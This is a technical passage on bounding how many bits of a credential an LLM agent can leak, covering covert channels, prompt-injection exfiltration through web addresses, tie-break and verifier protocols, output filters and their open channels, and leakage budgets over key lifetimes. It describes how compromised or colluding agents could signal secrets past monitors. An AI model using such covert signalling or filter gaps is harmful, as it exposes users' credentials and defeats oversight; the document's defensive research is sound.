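An agent rarely leaks everything in one action. Suppose it acts T times, and an observer can distinguish at most 2^ℓ alternatives each time. There are then at most 2^(Tℓ) possible transcripts, so L is at most T × ℓ. This limit holds even if the attacker bases each question on earlier replies. The possible conversations form a tree, and whatever the attacker asks, each point has at most 2^ℓ branches, so the tree has at most 2^(Tℓ) ends after T steps. At 1 bit per round, leaking the 68 bits in the earlier example takes at least 68 rounds.

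The total can fall well short of this limit. Smith compared two ways of questioning a system that answers only yes or no, so that each question leaks at most 1 bit. With a password check, "is the secret equal to g?", a "no" eliminates only one candidate, so k checks in a row can sort the secrets into only k + 1 groups. A hundred checks give 101 groups, or 6.7 bits, instead of 100 bits. With a comparison, "is the secret larger than g?", a well-chosen g halves the candidates each time, so k comparisons can produce 2^k groups, and 128 comparisons identify a 128-bit key. Smith was concerned that his measure gives 1 bit for either question even though repeating them can leak such different amounts. A defender can address this by assuming the faster sequence unless something rules it out.

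Later work justified the addition more rigorously. According to *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016), Espinoza and Smith showed how min-entropy leakage and min-capacity combine when several systems process the same secret. Barthe and Köpf examined the adaptive case, in which a later system receives both the secret and the output of an earlier one.

Only worst-case leakage figures can be safely added across messages. Two messages can reveal nothing about a key on their own but determine it together. An operator who measured each message separately and added the results would get zero. Counting the possible transcripts avoids this error because the count includes every pair of messages the agent could have sent.

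### Deliberate senders and accidental leaks

Researchers have studied unintended leaks for decades. For example, the time a computer takes to decrypt a message can depend slightly on the private key, so an attacker who times many decryptions may learn something about the key. Blinding, a common defence, randomises each message before decryption so that the attacker can no longer choose inputs whose timing is especially revealing. In *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, Köpf and Smith (2010) established limits on the min-entropy that a timing attack can extract despite blinding. These limits were tighter than earlier ones and apply directly to the chance of guessing the key in one try.

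Leakage through blinded timings can grow so slowly because the attacker keeps measuring the same quantity, with a little more precision each time. Suppose each decryption is either fast or slow, and the key affects only how often it is slow. The order of the results then adds no information about the key beyond the number of slow ones. After n decryptions, that number can take n + 1 values, from 0 to n, so it reveals at most log₂(n + 1) bits. A million decryptions therefore reveal at most 20 bits.

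A deliberate sender can use each action to convey something new. With the same two alternatives and a million actions, an agent that controls the timing can convey up to a million bits, enough for 7,800 keys of 128 bits. Estimates from accidental side channels suit an honest agent whose behaviour happens to vary with a secret, but they can greatly underestimate how much an agent leaks when it follows an attacker's instructions.

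Even with accidental leaks, a small number of possible observations does not make a system safe. Bucketing is a defence that releases results only at set times, so an attacker sees a few possible delays instead of many. Terauchi and Antonopoulos show in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing* that this is in general insufficient. But Köpf and Smith proved that bucketing combined with blinding preserves a standard form of security for public-key encryption against timing attacks.

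### Bits leaked per query in language models

Recent papers apply the same arithmetic to language models. The most extensive test comes from Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*. They treat an attack as an attempt to learn a target property T from what the model reveals in its reply, Z, and call the mutual information I(Z;T) the bits leaked per query. If the attacker will accept a failure probability of ε, their formula for the smallest number of queries is

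N_min = log₂(1/ε) ÷ I(Z;T).

At 0.1 bits per query and a tolerated failure rate of 1%, this gives 66 queries. Doubling the leakage halves the number.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested attacks on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract hidden instructions, obtain harmful answers, or recover text that a model had been made to forget. Some attacks revised their prompts after each reply, and others only paraphrased a fixed set. An attack took about a thousand queries when the attacker could see only the text of the answer, about a hundred when the attacker could also see the model's probabilities for each word, and a few dozen when the attacker could see the model's full written reasoning.

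The formula predicts that the number of queries falls in inverse proportion to leakage, which gives a line of slope −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales. The measured slopes were between −1.03 and −0.97 for attacks that adapted to the replies, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks that did not, so the attackers who did not adapt gained little from the extra information. This is good evidence that informative replies speed up adaptive attacks. All seven models are now old, so the query counts may not apply to current ones.

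None of these measurements involved a credential. In the experiments, T recorded only whether an attack had succeeded, so it held at most 1 bit. For hidden text, success meant a score of at least 0.80 on a measure of overlap with the original. That standard is sensible for a page of instructions but too loose for a credential, because an attacker who knew 24 of the 30 random characters in a GitHub token would still be missing about 36 bits.

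The formula is also unreliable as a general lower limit on the number of queries. Suppose T is the result of a fair coin toss and the model's reply reveals it without error. The reply leaks 1 bit, so the attacker needs only one query to be certain, but the formula gives about ten for a failure probability of one in a thousand. For a long key, the formula gives too few queries (only seven at 1 bit per query and a 1% failure probability) because it does not include the key's length.

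Kaneko and Baldwin also give a version that includes the length, based on Fano's inequality. Under this version, recovering a secret with K equally likely values takes at least ((1 − ε) × log₂ K − 1) ÷ I queries. A 128-bit key at 1 bit per query and a 1% failure rate then needs at least 126 queries, which is about right. For large K, they simplify this version back to the shorter formula, which omits the length.

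Even the longer version cannot show that a key is safe. Rearranged, it limits the chance of a successful guess to (total leaked bits + 1) ÷ 128. That limit is one in 128 even if nothing leaks, so it can never establish a chance as low as one in a million. Smith had found the same weakness in a 32-bit example where a program reveals five bits. Fano's inequality guarantees that a guess fails at least 81% of the time, but it actually fails more than 99.999999% of the time. The inequality can't be much stronger because it must also hold for programs that occasionally reveal everything.

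In *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025) consider a company assistant that can read confidential files and an attacker who extracts a secret from it through a series of mild questions. If each answer gives the attacker at most ℓ bits, learning a whole secret with H bits of entropy takes at least H ÷ ℓ questions. A forced yes-or-no answer can carry nearly 1 bit, and they report a case in which about n such questions recovered an n-bit secret, such as an API key, with a success rate above 99%.

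The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence for the estimates is weak. The paper announces measurements of bits leaked per query but has no section that reports them. The claim about n questions also requires a very reliable model. With 128 questions and no repeats, a 99% success rate allows only one wrong answer in about 12,700. At a lower estimate of 0.05 bits per query, for a model trained with a privacy technique, a 128-bit key would take 2,560 queries, but that figure is unreliable. The estimate comes from an illustrative graph in which half of the secret has leaked after ten queries. Ten queries at that rate would leak half a bit, which is half of the secret only if the secret is 1 bit long.

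### Why a lower estimate cannot show that a key is safe

The bound G × 2^(L−H) is reliable only if L is at least as large as the true leakage, and most measurements tend to underestimate leakage. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated it by training a neural network to detect the connection between the models' replies and the success of an attack. Their methods give lower bounds on the mutual information, because the network may miss connections that exist. They took the highest of three such estimates and called the result conservative, which is reasonable when the aim is to show that information leaks. But a defender needs an estimate that errs on the high side, and the highest of three lower bounds may still be below the true leakage.

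If an agent and an attacker share a code that the measuring network has never seen, the replies may look unrelated to the key, and the network's estimate of the leak may be close to zero even though the entire key leaks. More generally, *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proved that the statistics of an agent's messages do not determine how much private information the messages convey.

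Tests can miss rare leaks even when the agent doesn't use a code. If testers run the agent that reveals its key 1% of the time, they have a 60% chance of seeing no leak in 50 runs. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2^(−20), they would need about 3.1 million runs without a leak. Even then, the result would apply only to the conditions they tested, and an agent that leaks on a particular instruction may never receive it in testing.

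Engineers who protect chips have long faced this asymmetry. In *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis*, which covers attacks that extract keys by measuring a chip's power consumption, Kocher (2015) observes that testers can demonstrate conclusively that a chip is insecure, but evidence that it is secure is more open-ended. Similarly, a test that finds an agent leaking 40 bits is a good reason to act, but a test that finds no leak does not lower the upper limit on what the agent could leak.

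Upper limits have to come from restrictions on what the agent can do. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) treats the model as an adversary and places a fixed checkpoint between it and the outside world. The number of possible results from the checkpoint limits the leak. If the checkpoint allows ten kinds of action and refuses everything else, it has eleven possible results, which carry at most about 3.5 bits per request. This limit doesn't depend on the model's motives or skill, but it counts only the kind of action. A request to read a file also includes a file name, and a free choice among a million names would add about 20 bits.

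## How many bits one agent action can carry

An agent that can choose freely among N permitted actions conveys at most log₂ N bits per action. This bound is the transcript count applied to a single step.

N, the number of possible actions, is hard to count because one action usually contains several choices. Suppose an agent files a report with one of 32 tools, marks it with one of four priorities and attaches four documents in any order. It can do this in 32 × 4 × 24 = 3,072 ways. The choice of tool carries 5 bits, the priority 2 and the document order about 4.6, for a total of about 11.6 bits. An operator who counted only the tools would miss more than half of that total.

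### Answers, menus, batches and text

| Action | Distinguishable options | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Answer yes, answer no or stay silent | 3 | 1.6 |
| Pick one tool from a menu of 32 | 32 | 5 |
| Send 4 items in any order | 24 | 4.6 |
| Send 12 items in any order | 479 million | 28.8 |
| Write 30 words, with two suitable choices for each | 1.07 billion | 30 |

A yes-or-no answer can carry more than one bit if the observer knows when to expect a reply, because silence is then a third option. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, accepts a minimum leak of one bit, since a compromised agent can always choose whether to send a message.

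A batch of N items has N! possible orders (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), a number that grows very quickly with N. A batch of 35 items has more possible orders than a 128-bit key has values, so in principle the order of one batch could convey the whole key. The count falls when the task rules out some orders. If the first of four documents must come before the second, only 12 of the 24 orders remain and the agent loses one bit. The operator's software can remove the agent's choice of order by sorting every batch by a fixed rule before sending it.

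Free text has no natural count of possible messages. A 280-character message could be any of about 2^1,840 strings of printable characters, but 1,840 bits is a useless upper limit, though a correct one, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish. The 30 bits in the table come from a modest assumption about how much freedom a writer has, and a longer message could carry more.

The next table shows how many actions it takes to leak a secret at three of these rates. The 88-bit column is for a 128-bit key when the attacker can test 2^40 candidates offline. The last column is for the random part of a GitHub personal access token.

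| Bits per action | Actions for 88 bits | Actions for 128 bits | Actions for 178.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 128 | 179 |
| 5 | 18 | 26 | 36 |
| 30 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The number of bits an action can carry is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, so halving an agent's options removes only one bit per action. Getting from 30 bits down to 5 means cutting about a billion options to 32. Replacing free text with a short menu therefore reduces the capacity far more than banning a few suspicious phrases, which barely changes it.

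### OpenAI's rule for automatic web requests

A web address can carry data to whoever runs the site, because the server's logs can show the full address of each request. If an attacker tricks an agent into loading an address that contains a key, a single request can leak the whole key, since 128 bits fit in 22 characters. The user may notice nothing, because chat programs often load link previews and embedded images in the background. In a local test, *Silent Egress* (2026) found that automatic previews let an attacker trigger an unintended outbound request with a probability of about 0.89. Checks on the assistant's visible answer missed 95% of the successful attacks.

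OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule that limits which addresses ChatGPT and its agents load automatically. OpenAI runs a crawler that scans public web pages and records their addresses. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent loads an address, OpenAI's software checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If it has, the agent can load it. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

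OpenAI had considered a list of trusted sites, which is simpler. But many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at a trusted site can end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent false alarms, and people learn to click through them.

The rule stops an agent from quietly loading an address that it has just composed to include a secret, but the agent can still choose which of the recorded addresses to load. OpenAI acknowledges this remaining channel in its paper *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red.

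Here N is the number of recorded pages whose visits the attacker can observe, which is far smaller than the number in the whole index. With 1,000 such pages, each request conveys at most about 10 bits, so a 128-bit key takes 13 requests instead of one. Each further bit per request doubles the number of pages the crawler must already have recorded. Conveying the whole key in one request would take 2^128 pages, so the rule prevents that kind of leak.

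Embrace The Red also suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. This helps less as the number of observable pages grows. With 32 pages and no repeats, a session allows about 2^119 different sequences of visits, which is too few to convey a whole 128-bit key but enough for the 88 bits that the offline attacker needs. With 1,000 pages, the restriction makes almost no difference, and 13 visits are still enough for the whole key.

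Hiding the order of the visits helps more. The blog notes that requests may arrive out of order, which makes the attack harder. If the attacker could learn only which of the 32 pages the agent visited, a session would convey at most 32 bits. With 1,000 pages, losing the order would raise the number of visits the attacker needs from 13 to 19.

All of these counts assume that every request goes through the check. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI's macOS and iOS apps at one time lacked an earlier version of it. A user can also release a whole key with one click by approving an unverified address. OpenAI says the rule is meant only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself and does not make the pages trustworthy. Anthropic similarly lets Claude fetch only addresses that the user entered or its search tool returned, but Willison (2026) describes a gap in that rule that also involved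 the choice among permitted links.

### Typed calls

An agent that works inside a company often needs far fewer options than one that browses the web. Metere places a fixed checkpoint between a model and the outside world. The checkpoint uses typed dispatch, which means it passes only calls labelled with a capability, such as reading a file, from a finite set D that the operator has declared. Because the checkpoint can also refuse a call, each call conveys at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits.

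These small amounts add up over a session. With ten declared capabilities, eight calls can produce 11^8 (about 210 million) different sequences of results, which is 27.7 bits. About 37 calls could carry 128 bits, and 100 calls could carry 346.

The bound holds only if the software around the model prevents calls from reaching the outside world by another path and ensures that each declared action does only what its label says. A script launched under a harmless label could open its own network connection, so Metere adds a separate analysis of the scripts' code. Plain messages to the user do not invoke a capability, so they fall outside the bound, and Metere lists them as a remaining risk.

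The count leaves out the details inside each call, such as file names, but an operator can count those too by restricting them to lists. If each of the ten capabilities has 100 approved targets, there are 1,001 possible results and a limit of 10 bits per call. But if even one capability accepts free text, the agent has roughly as much freedom as in an ordinary message.

### Fixed tie-breaks between valid plans

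An agent limited to a short list still has a choice if several entries would do the job equally well. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, proved that if M plans all satisfy the rules and colluding agents can choose among them, that choice can convey log₂ M bits. Choosing among eight equally good schedules can therefore convey 3 bits. Standardising the wording does not help, because the agent conveys the information through which plan it picks.

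The remedy is a fixed tie-break, a rule outside the agent's control that picks one of the valid plans. Tailor's protocol picks with public random numbers, so the agent cannot keep drawing until it gets a result that suits it. A small program called a verifier then checks each message before it can affect the rest of the system. It rejects the message unless it follows the current policy and the tie-break, puts every field in a standard form and continues correctly from the last accepted message.

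A tie-break works only if the operator's software can recognise all the valid alternatives. That is realistic when choosing among eight schedules but much harder for a programming task, which may have thousands of acceptable solutions.

Tailor also proved an upper limit on the total leakage from a series of messages. The limit is the leakage through the checked content plus allowances for channels the verifier does not fully control, such as timing and changes to the agent's environment. The theorem assumes these allowances are large enough, so someone has to establish that separately. The limit also uses mutual information, so it has the weakness Smith identified in averages.

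To test the protocol, Tailor used decoders, programs that guess a hidden state from the accepted messages. A decoder's advantage is how much more often it is right than the best blind guess. Under strict conditions, the largest advantage was zero and the estimated leakage was 0.0636 bits. In a broader test with small open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the advantage was about 2 percentage points for summarising but 35 points for planning and negotiation. The theorem predicts such a difference because planning leaves more valid alternatives open.

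Tailor also let an attacking program search for better signalling strategies. The worst-case leakage estimate was 2.585 bits, the amount a free choice among six options can carry.

Much simpler defences did well in the same study. Without any defence, the decoders had an average advantage of 31.5 points, and logging the messages without blocking any left that figure unchanged. Requiring a fixed message format reduced it to zero, and the agents also scored higher on their tasks. The full protocol adds cryptographic proof that each message satisfied the checks, which matters if the parties do not trust each other's software. However, the median delay was 27.5 seconds when every message had a proof. When only about one in six had one, the delay for the others fell to less than a millisecond.

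One researcher ran these tests on his own protocol, using small models that are now dated. A decoder's failure is also weaker evidence than a count.

### Messages that the task already determines

The operator does not need a tie-break if a task has only one right answer, because an agent that does the task correctly has no choice left. Pandey and colleagues tested this idea with synthetic incident records. An agent reads a record and writes a short message from which a receiver works out which of 16 routes the incident should take. The record also contains administrative details the receiver does not need, and the researchers measured how much the message revealed about one yes-or-no detail. When the message was free text, a dishonest sender conveyed the detail in all 8,192 test rounds, with 98.6% routing accuracy, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender.

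The researchers then put a trusted program between the sender and the receiver. The program reads the route from the message, discards the text and sends a standard message for that route, or a standard rejection if it cannot find a valid one. The substitution did not change any of the receiver's decisions in 57,344 comparisons.

Each message is one of 17 standard messages, so it can carry at most 4.1 bits. The limit on private information is much lower because the record dictates the correct route, and a sender can convey something else only by choosing a wrong one. The dishonest sender misrouted 1.4% of the incidents. Pandey and colleagues proved that, at that rate, its messages could reveal at most 0.028 bits about the yes-or-no detail, which is twice the misrouting rate. Allowing for sampling error in that rate raises the limit to 0.033 bits.

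The proof assumes that the detail is equally likely to be yes or no for every route. It also assumes that the program in the middle is trustworthy and that the receiver acts only on the standard message, so the result does not cover a receiver that needs free text. Under these conditions, the limit applies to any sender with that error rate, including one that shares a secret key with the receiver.

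Pandey and colleagues also give a higher limit, 0.163 bits per message, which covers everything private in the record and doesn't assume that any detail is evenly balanced. This is the relevant limit for a credential. At that rate, a 128-bit key would take nearly 800 messages, but only 32 if the agent could choose freely among the 17 standard messages.

That extra protection lasts only as long as somebody checks that the routes are right. The operator needs to look for short runs of errors as well as the average error rate, because 32 wrong routes in a row would be only 1.4% of 2,300 incidents.

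### Measuring a filter when the options cannot be counted

Many agents have to write ordinary prose, so the operator cannot limit them to 17 standard messages. The operator can instead rewrite the outgoing text so that little of the agent's choice survives. In May 2026 Metere published tests of such a filter, which he built at his own company, Enclawed. All outgoing text passes through ten stages. Some put it into a standard form, for example by removing invisible characters, and others search for secrets, rephrase sentences or control when messages leave. The filter also keeps a ledger of the estimated bits sent to each destination and limits the total for each.

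Metere assumed that the agent was already compromised and that the attacker knew about the filter but could not alter it. He wrote pairs of programs, one to hide random bits in harmless messages and the other to try to read them after filtering. He estimated the remaining capacity as the mutual information between the hidden bits and the bits the second program read. If the second program does no better than chance, the filter has reduced the capacity by 100%. These estimates tend to be slightly too high in small samples, so Metere applied a standard correction.

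The filter reduced capacity by an average of 60.2% across eleven text and timing channels in its default setting, and by 100% with every stage enforced. Each channel was tested 20 times in each setting. By default, several stages only record what they would have changed, so that a newly installed filter does not damage legitimate messages.

The 60.2% average is a poor measure of safety because an attacker needs only one open channel. Of the nine channels for which Metere lists individual default results, the filter closed five completely and left four completely open. The default setting flagged every attempt, but the message still went out.

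Full enforcement closed every tested channel, but it delayed messages and sometimes reworded them. Rounding the times at which messages were sent still let through about a fifth of the information hidden in their timing, and Metere had to release messages at a constant pace to stop the rest. The 100% figure applies only to the hiding methods he built, each paired with one reading program. Another method might get past all ten stages, and Metere proposes that other researchers add new methods to the test. Twenty trials can also miss an occasional failure.

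Metere ran similar tests on images and audio. Across all three media, the filter reduced 14 of the 15 hiding methods to zero. The exception was the average brightness of an image, which a filter cannot fix at a single value without ruining the picture. Metere instead rounded it to one of eight levels, so it can convey at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image. A 128-bit key would then need at least 43 images if brightness were the only channel. This limit is weaker than a reduction to zero but more dependable, because it follows from the number of levels and holds for any hiding method that uses brightness.

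### Capacity and actual use

These limits describe what an agent could convey, but most agents are not trying to convey anything. A covert leak needs a motive, a receiver who can see the agent's actions, and a convention that tells the receiver how to read them. Pandey and colleagues cite earlier work on secret collusion between agents that considers incentives and common knowledge as well as communication channels. An operator who removes every free choice may therefore be accepting delays and lost flexibility to prevent a leak that would never have happened.

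This is a reasonable objection to the fear that ordinary agents will covertly leak keys by themselves. It is much weaker against prompt injection, because the attacker is the receiver and can supply both the motive and the convention in the injected text. Current models vary widely in how they respond to such text. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that a planted secret leaked in up to 100% of trials with a model accessed through its API, but in none of 48 trials in the ChatGPT product. These trials tested whether a model obeys an injected instruction to leak, not how well it can signal covertly once it obeys.

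Actual leaks may also be well below capacity. *Silent Egress* reports that splitting the secret across several requests reduced one measure of successful leakage by 73% in its tests. Such results can help an operator decide which channels to fix first, but they are a poor basis for a permanent limit because a more capable model may make fewer mistakes, whereas the number of permitted actions changes only when the operator changes it.

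Because leaked bits need a receiver, operators can also easily lower the count by limiting who can see what the agent does. The ticket priorities in the earlier example convey nothing to an outsider if only the company's staff can see them.

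## Rate limits and leakage budgets over a credential's lifetime

A limit on the bits in each action protects a credential only if the credential expires before enough bits leak to reveal it. Operators therefore have to set any limit according to the credential's lifetime, T, which runs from its issue until it expires or somebody revokes it. An early set of official limits on covert channels is based only on speed. Those limits are reasonable for the classified files they were meant to protect, but far too loose for a key.

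### The Orange Book's thresholds

The US Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book, first appeared on 15 August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives system developers three speeds to work with:

- Above 100 bits per second, a covert channel is "high" in bandwidth. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and the guideline's reasoning is that nobody should call a system secure if it can leak as fast as a common device prints.
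- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Above 0.1 bits per second, or one bit in ten seconds, the system should be able to record the channel's use wherever possible, so that administrators can detect a significant leak and deal with it.

The table shows how long a leak takes at each speed. The 88-bit column is for a 128-bit key when the attacker can test the remaining 2^40 candidates offline.

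| Bits per second | 88 bits | 128-bit key | One-megabyte document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 22 hours |
| 1 | 88 seconds | 2 minutes | 93 days |
| 0.1 | 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 2.5 years |

An administrator who reads the logs every week has a good chance of stopping a document leak that takes 2.5 years, but a key leaks at the same speed in 21 minutes. Over 90 days, a channel running at 0.1 bits per second can carry 777,600 bits, enough for 6,075 keys of 128 bits. The thresholds also apply to each channel separately, so ten channels at 0.09 bits per second would all fall below the recording threshold but could together carry a 128-bit key in less than two and a half minutes.

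The guideline allows slow channels because removing them is expensive. Many are deeply ingrained in a system's design, and the techniques that slow them down often slow down legitimate users too. *Covert Channels*, by Moskowitz and Kang, describes the same conflict between high security and a system's usefulness and proposes trade-offs. It also argues that nobody can eliminate covert channels completely without significant operational costs, which Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, considers a reasonable argument.

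### Why capacity misjudges short secrets

Moskowitz and Kang, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, also objected to judging a covert channel's danger by its capacity alone, as analysts traditionally had. They introduced another measure, the **small message criterion**, to account for short messages, which a channel may carry even if its long-run speed is negligible.

In an extreme case, a channel with zero capacity can still leak a credential. Suppose an operator's software makes an agent wait one second before its first yes-or-no message, two seconds before its second, three before its third, and so on. Capacity is a long-run rate, and the message rate keeps falling towards zero, so the channel's capacity is exactly zero. But the first 128 messages take only 1 + 2 + … + 128 = 8,256 seconds, so the agent can leak a 128-bit key in under two hours and twenty minutes. Leaking a one-megabyte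 document this way would take about a million years.

An average rate can mislead in the same way. An agent that sends a whole key in one message and then nothing for a year leaks an average of 0.000004 bits per second, about 25,000 times slower than the Orange Book's recording threshold. The operator needs to know how many bits in total can leak before the credential expires, however unevenly they leak.

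### The lifetime condition

That total can be worked out from the guessing bound, by which an attacker with L leaked bits and G guesses finds a uniformly random key with a probability of at most G × 2^(L−H). Suppose the operator is willing to accept a chance of loss of 2^(−s). If at most r bits can leave per unit of time, then L is at most rT over the credential's lifetime, and the operator needs

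G × 2^(rT−H) < 2^(−s).

Taking base-2 logarithms gives log₂ G + rT − H < −s, which rearranges to

**rT + log₂ G + s < H.**

The key's H bits must cover the bits that leak, the bits the attacker can find by guessing, and a safety margin of s bits. If the key has 128 bits, the attacker can make 2^40 guesses, and the accepted risk is about one in a million (s = 20), the leakage budget is 128 − 40 − 20 = 68 bits.

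Other credentials have very different budgets at the same accepted risk:

| Credential | H | Budget against 100 online guesses | Budget against 2^40 offline guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | 19.9 | none | none |
| Shortest permitted session secret | 64 | 37 | 4 |
| 128-bit key | 128 | 101 | 68 |
| GitHub personal access token | 178.6 | 152 | 118.6 |
| 256-bit token-signing key | 256 | 229 | 196 |

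The six-digit code has no budget because 100 guesses exceed the accepted risk even if nothing leaks.

A long credential lifetime is much harder to compensate for than a powerful attacker, because the terms of the condition grow at different rates. Doubling the attacker's computing power adds one bit to log₂ G. If the operator wants a risk ten times smaller, s rises by 3.3 bits. But doubling the credential's lifetime doubles rT.

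The condition can also be applied per action instead of per unit of time. If an agent takes 200 actions during the life of a 128-bit key, a budget of 68 bits allows 0.34 bits per action, or about one free yes-or-no choice in every three actions. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day for 90 days takes 900,000, which lowers the allowance to less than 0.0001 bits per action, or one free yes-or-no choice in about 13,000 actions. The operator would have to fix everything else an outsider could see, and few useful agents could work under that restriction.

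In units of time, 68 bits allow:

| Lifetime of the key | One bit every |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 1 hour | 53 seconds |
| 1 day | 21 minutes |
| 90 days | 32 hours |
| 1 year | 5.4 days |

The Orange Book's recording threshold would be low enough for a key that expired after 11 minutes, but it is about 11,000 times too high for a 90-day key.

As with the guessing bound, the rate r must be based on a count of transcripts, not on mutual information, which can be low even when the whole key leaks in rare cases.

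### What rotation resets

Rotating a credential means issuing a new one and revoking the old one. If the issuer generates the new key independently, neither the bits leaked about the old key nor the attacker's failed guesses at it help in guessing the new one, and L resets to zero. An agent whose key changes every day can therefore leak 90 times as much over 90 days as one that keeps the same key, for the same risk per key.

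More keys also give the attacker more chances to get one. A year of hourly rotation uses 8,760 keys, and if the attacker has a one-in-a-million chance with each, the chance of losing at least one is about 0.9%. To keep the yearly risk at one in a million, the operator has to raise s by log₂ 8,760, or about 13 bits, which reduces the budget for each key from 68 bits to 55. Rotation is still well worth it, since it raises the leakage budget from 68 bits a year to 55 bits an hour, about 7,000 times as much.

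A shorter lifetime also reduces the number of guesses an attacker can make, though this helps much less. At 1,000 online attempts per second, replacing a 90-day key with an hourly one cuts the guesses from about 2^33 to 2^22, a reduction of 11 bits. Offline, 2^40 guesses may take only 18 minutes, so expiry does little to protect even an hourly key.

Several things can make the real lifetime longer than the one on the schedule:

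- Operators often leave the old key working for a while so that every program has time to switch. A daily key with a one-day overlap has a lifetime of two days.
- Something has to authorise each new key. If the agent can read a 90-day login secret that it exchanges for hourly tokens, an attacker will prefer the login secret, which has had 90 days to leak.
- A new secret may depend on the old one. Somebody who changes a password from "Autumn1!" to "Autumn2!" has reset very little.

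Rotation also can't undo anything the attacker did while the old key worked, such as copying a database or creating a second account.

### Parallel agents and new sessions

The leaked bits, L, include everything an observer can learn about a credential from every agent that holds it. If k agents share a key and each can leak at rate r, the numbers of possible transcripts multiply, so the bits add up and the condition becomes

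krT + log₂ G + s < H.

Fifty agents that share a daily key also share its leakage budget of 68 bits a day, which is 1.36 bits per agent. If an operator tests one agent, finds that it stays within 68 bits a day, and then deploys fifty copies, together they could leak up to 3,400 bits a day, enough for 26 whole keys.

New sessions have the same effect as more agents. Suppose an operator ends any conversation that has leaked ten bits. One conversation leaves a 128-bit key practically unguessable, but seven together can leak 70 bits, which is over the budget. A support agent that handles 1,000 conversations a day with the same key could leak 10,000 bits a day without exceeding ten bits in any conversation.

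The total leakage is smaller if no single attacker sees all the conversations. An operator could keep a separate total for each customer, but it would need to know that no two customers are the same person or working together. On a service where anyone can open an account for free, it is safer to assume that one attacker can see every public conversation. Giving each agent its own credential also separates the totals, because leaks about one agent's key then reveal nothing about another's.

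### Why output limits work better for model weights

Limits on outgoing data look much more promising when the secret is as large as a model's weights.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. An attacker who controlled the server and could use all of that traffic would need about a day to take the weights. The paper's defence extends this to more than 200 days.

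Checking a model's outputs can limit how much an attacker leaks without reducing the traffic. Language models pick each word partly at random, but a computer generates that randomness from a starting number called a seed. A separate, trusted server can therefore repeat the calculation with the same seed and check whether the model would have produced that text. Repeated runs don't match perfectly because of tiny differences in how hardware does arithmetic, so the checker has to tolerate some variation, and the attacker can hide information only in that variation. For one open model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that this leaves less than 0.5% of the attacker's original capacity, with a false-alarm rate under 1%.

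Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds at which model weights can be stolen. A fast theft finishes before people can react, one that takes days or weeks gives a security team time to intervene, and one that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. A detector forces the attacker to go slowly or get caught, and a slow theft of weights can fail.

Even the slow option can leak credentials quickly. Half a per cent of 1,000 gigabytes is 5 gigabytes a day, enough for about 3,600 128-bit keys every second. A rate a million times lower would still let through 312 keys a day.

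Checking the calculation would also miss the main way an agent might leak a key. The method detects a server that tampers with a model's output, but if a prompt injection causes the model itself to leak a key, the text comes from a correct run of the model and passes the check. Rinberg and colleagues exclude the equivalent case for weights, in which a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour.

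Capping the bytes an agent may send would not work for a credential either. A cap can protect model weights because, at least over a short period, honest traffic is small compared with the weights, so the cap can allow the traffic and still keep the weights from getting out. But 68 bits is only eight characters of ordinary text, and an agent limited to eight characters over the whole life of a key could not do anything. The operator has to count the choices in each message against the leakage budget, rather than the message's length.

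### Four running budgets

A leakage budget counts every message toward a running total and blocks or reviews the agent's output when the total reaches a cap. Four recent designs keep such a total. Metere's outgoing-message filter keeps a separate total for each destination. In *L3M*, an Amazon system for running agents, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) propose metering everything that enters or leaves an agent. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a cumulative budget for what they disclose to each other. Chauhan and Revankar's NIMBUS adds up estimated leakage over a conversation.

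A leakage budget can fail in two ways. It can count less leakage than actually occurs, or its running total can reset to zero while the credential is still valid.

| Budget | What it charges | Proven upper bound? | What starts a new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metere's ledger | bits that a scanner finds in a message | no, an estimate | a new destination |
| L3M | the full size of a message, or log₂ N for a choice among N options | yes, if it meters every route; not yet built | a new agent that reads the key |
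| MNC | the rise in a risk score | no, an estimate that is not in bits | a new disclosure history |
| NIMBUS | a learned score of at most 4.09 bits per turn | no, an estimate that tends to be low | a new conversation |

Metere's ledger gives each destination a leaky bucket, here a store of bits that refills at a set rate. A scanner estimates how much hidden information each message could carry, and the filter subtracts that amount from the bucket. Once the bucket is empty, the filter delays or cancels further suspicious messages to that destination.

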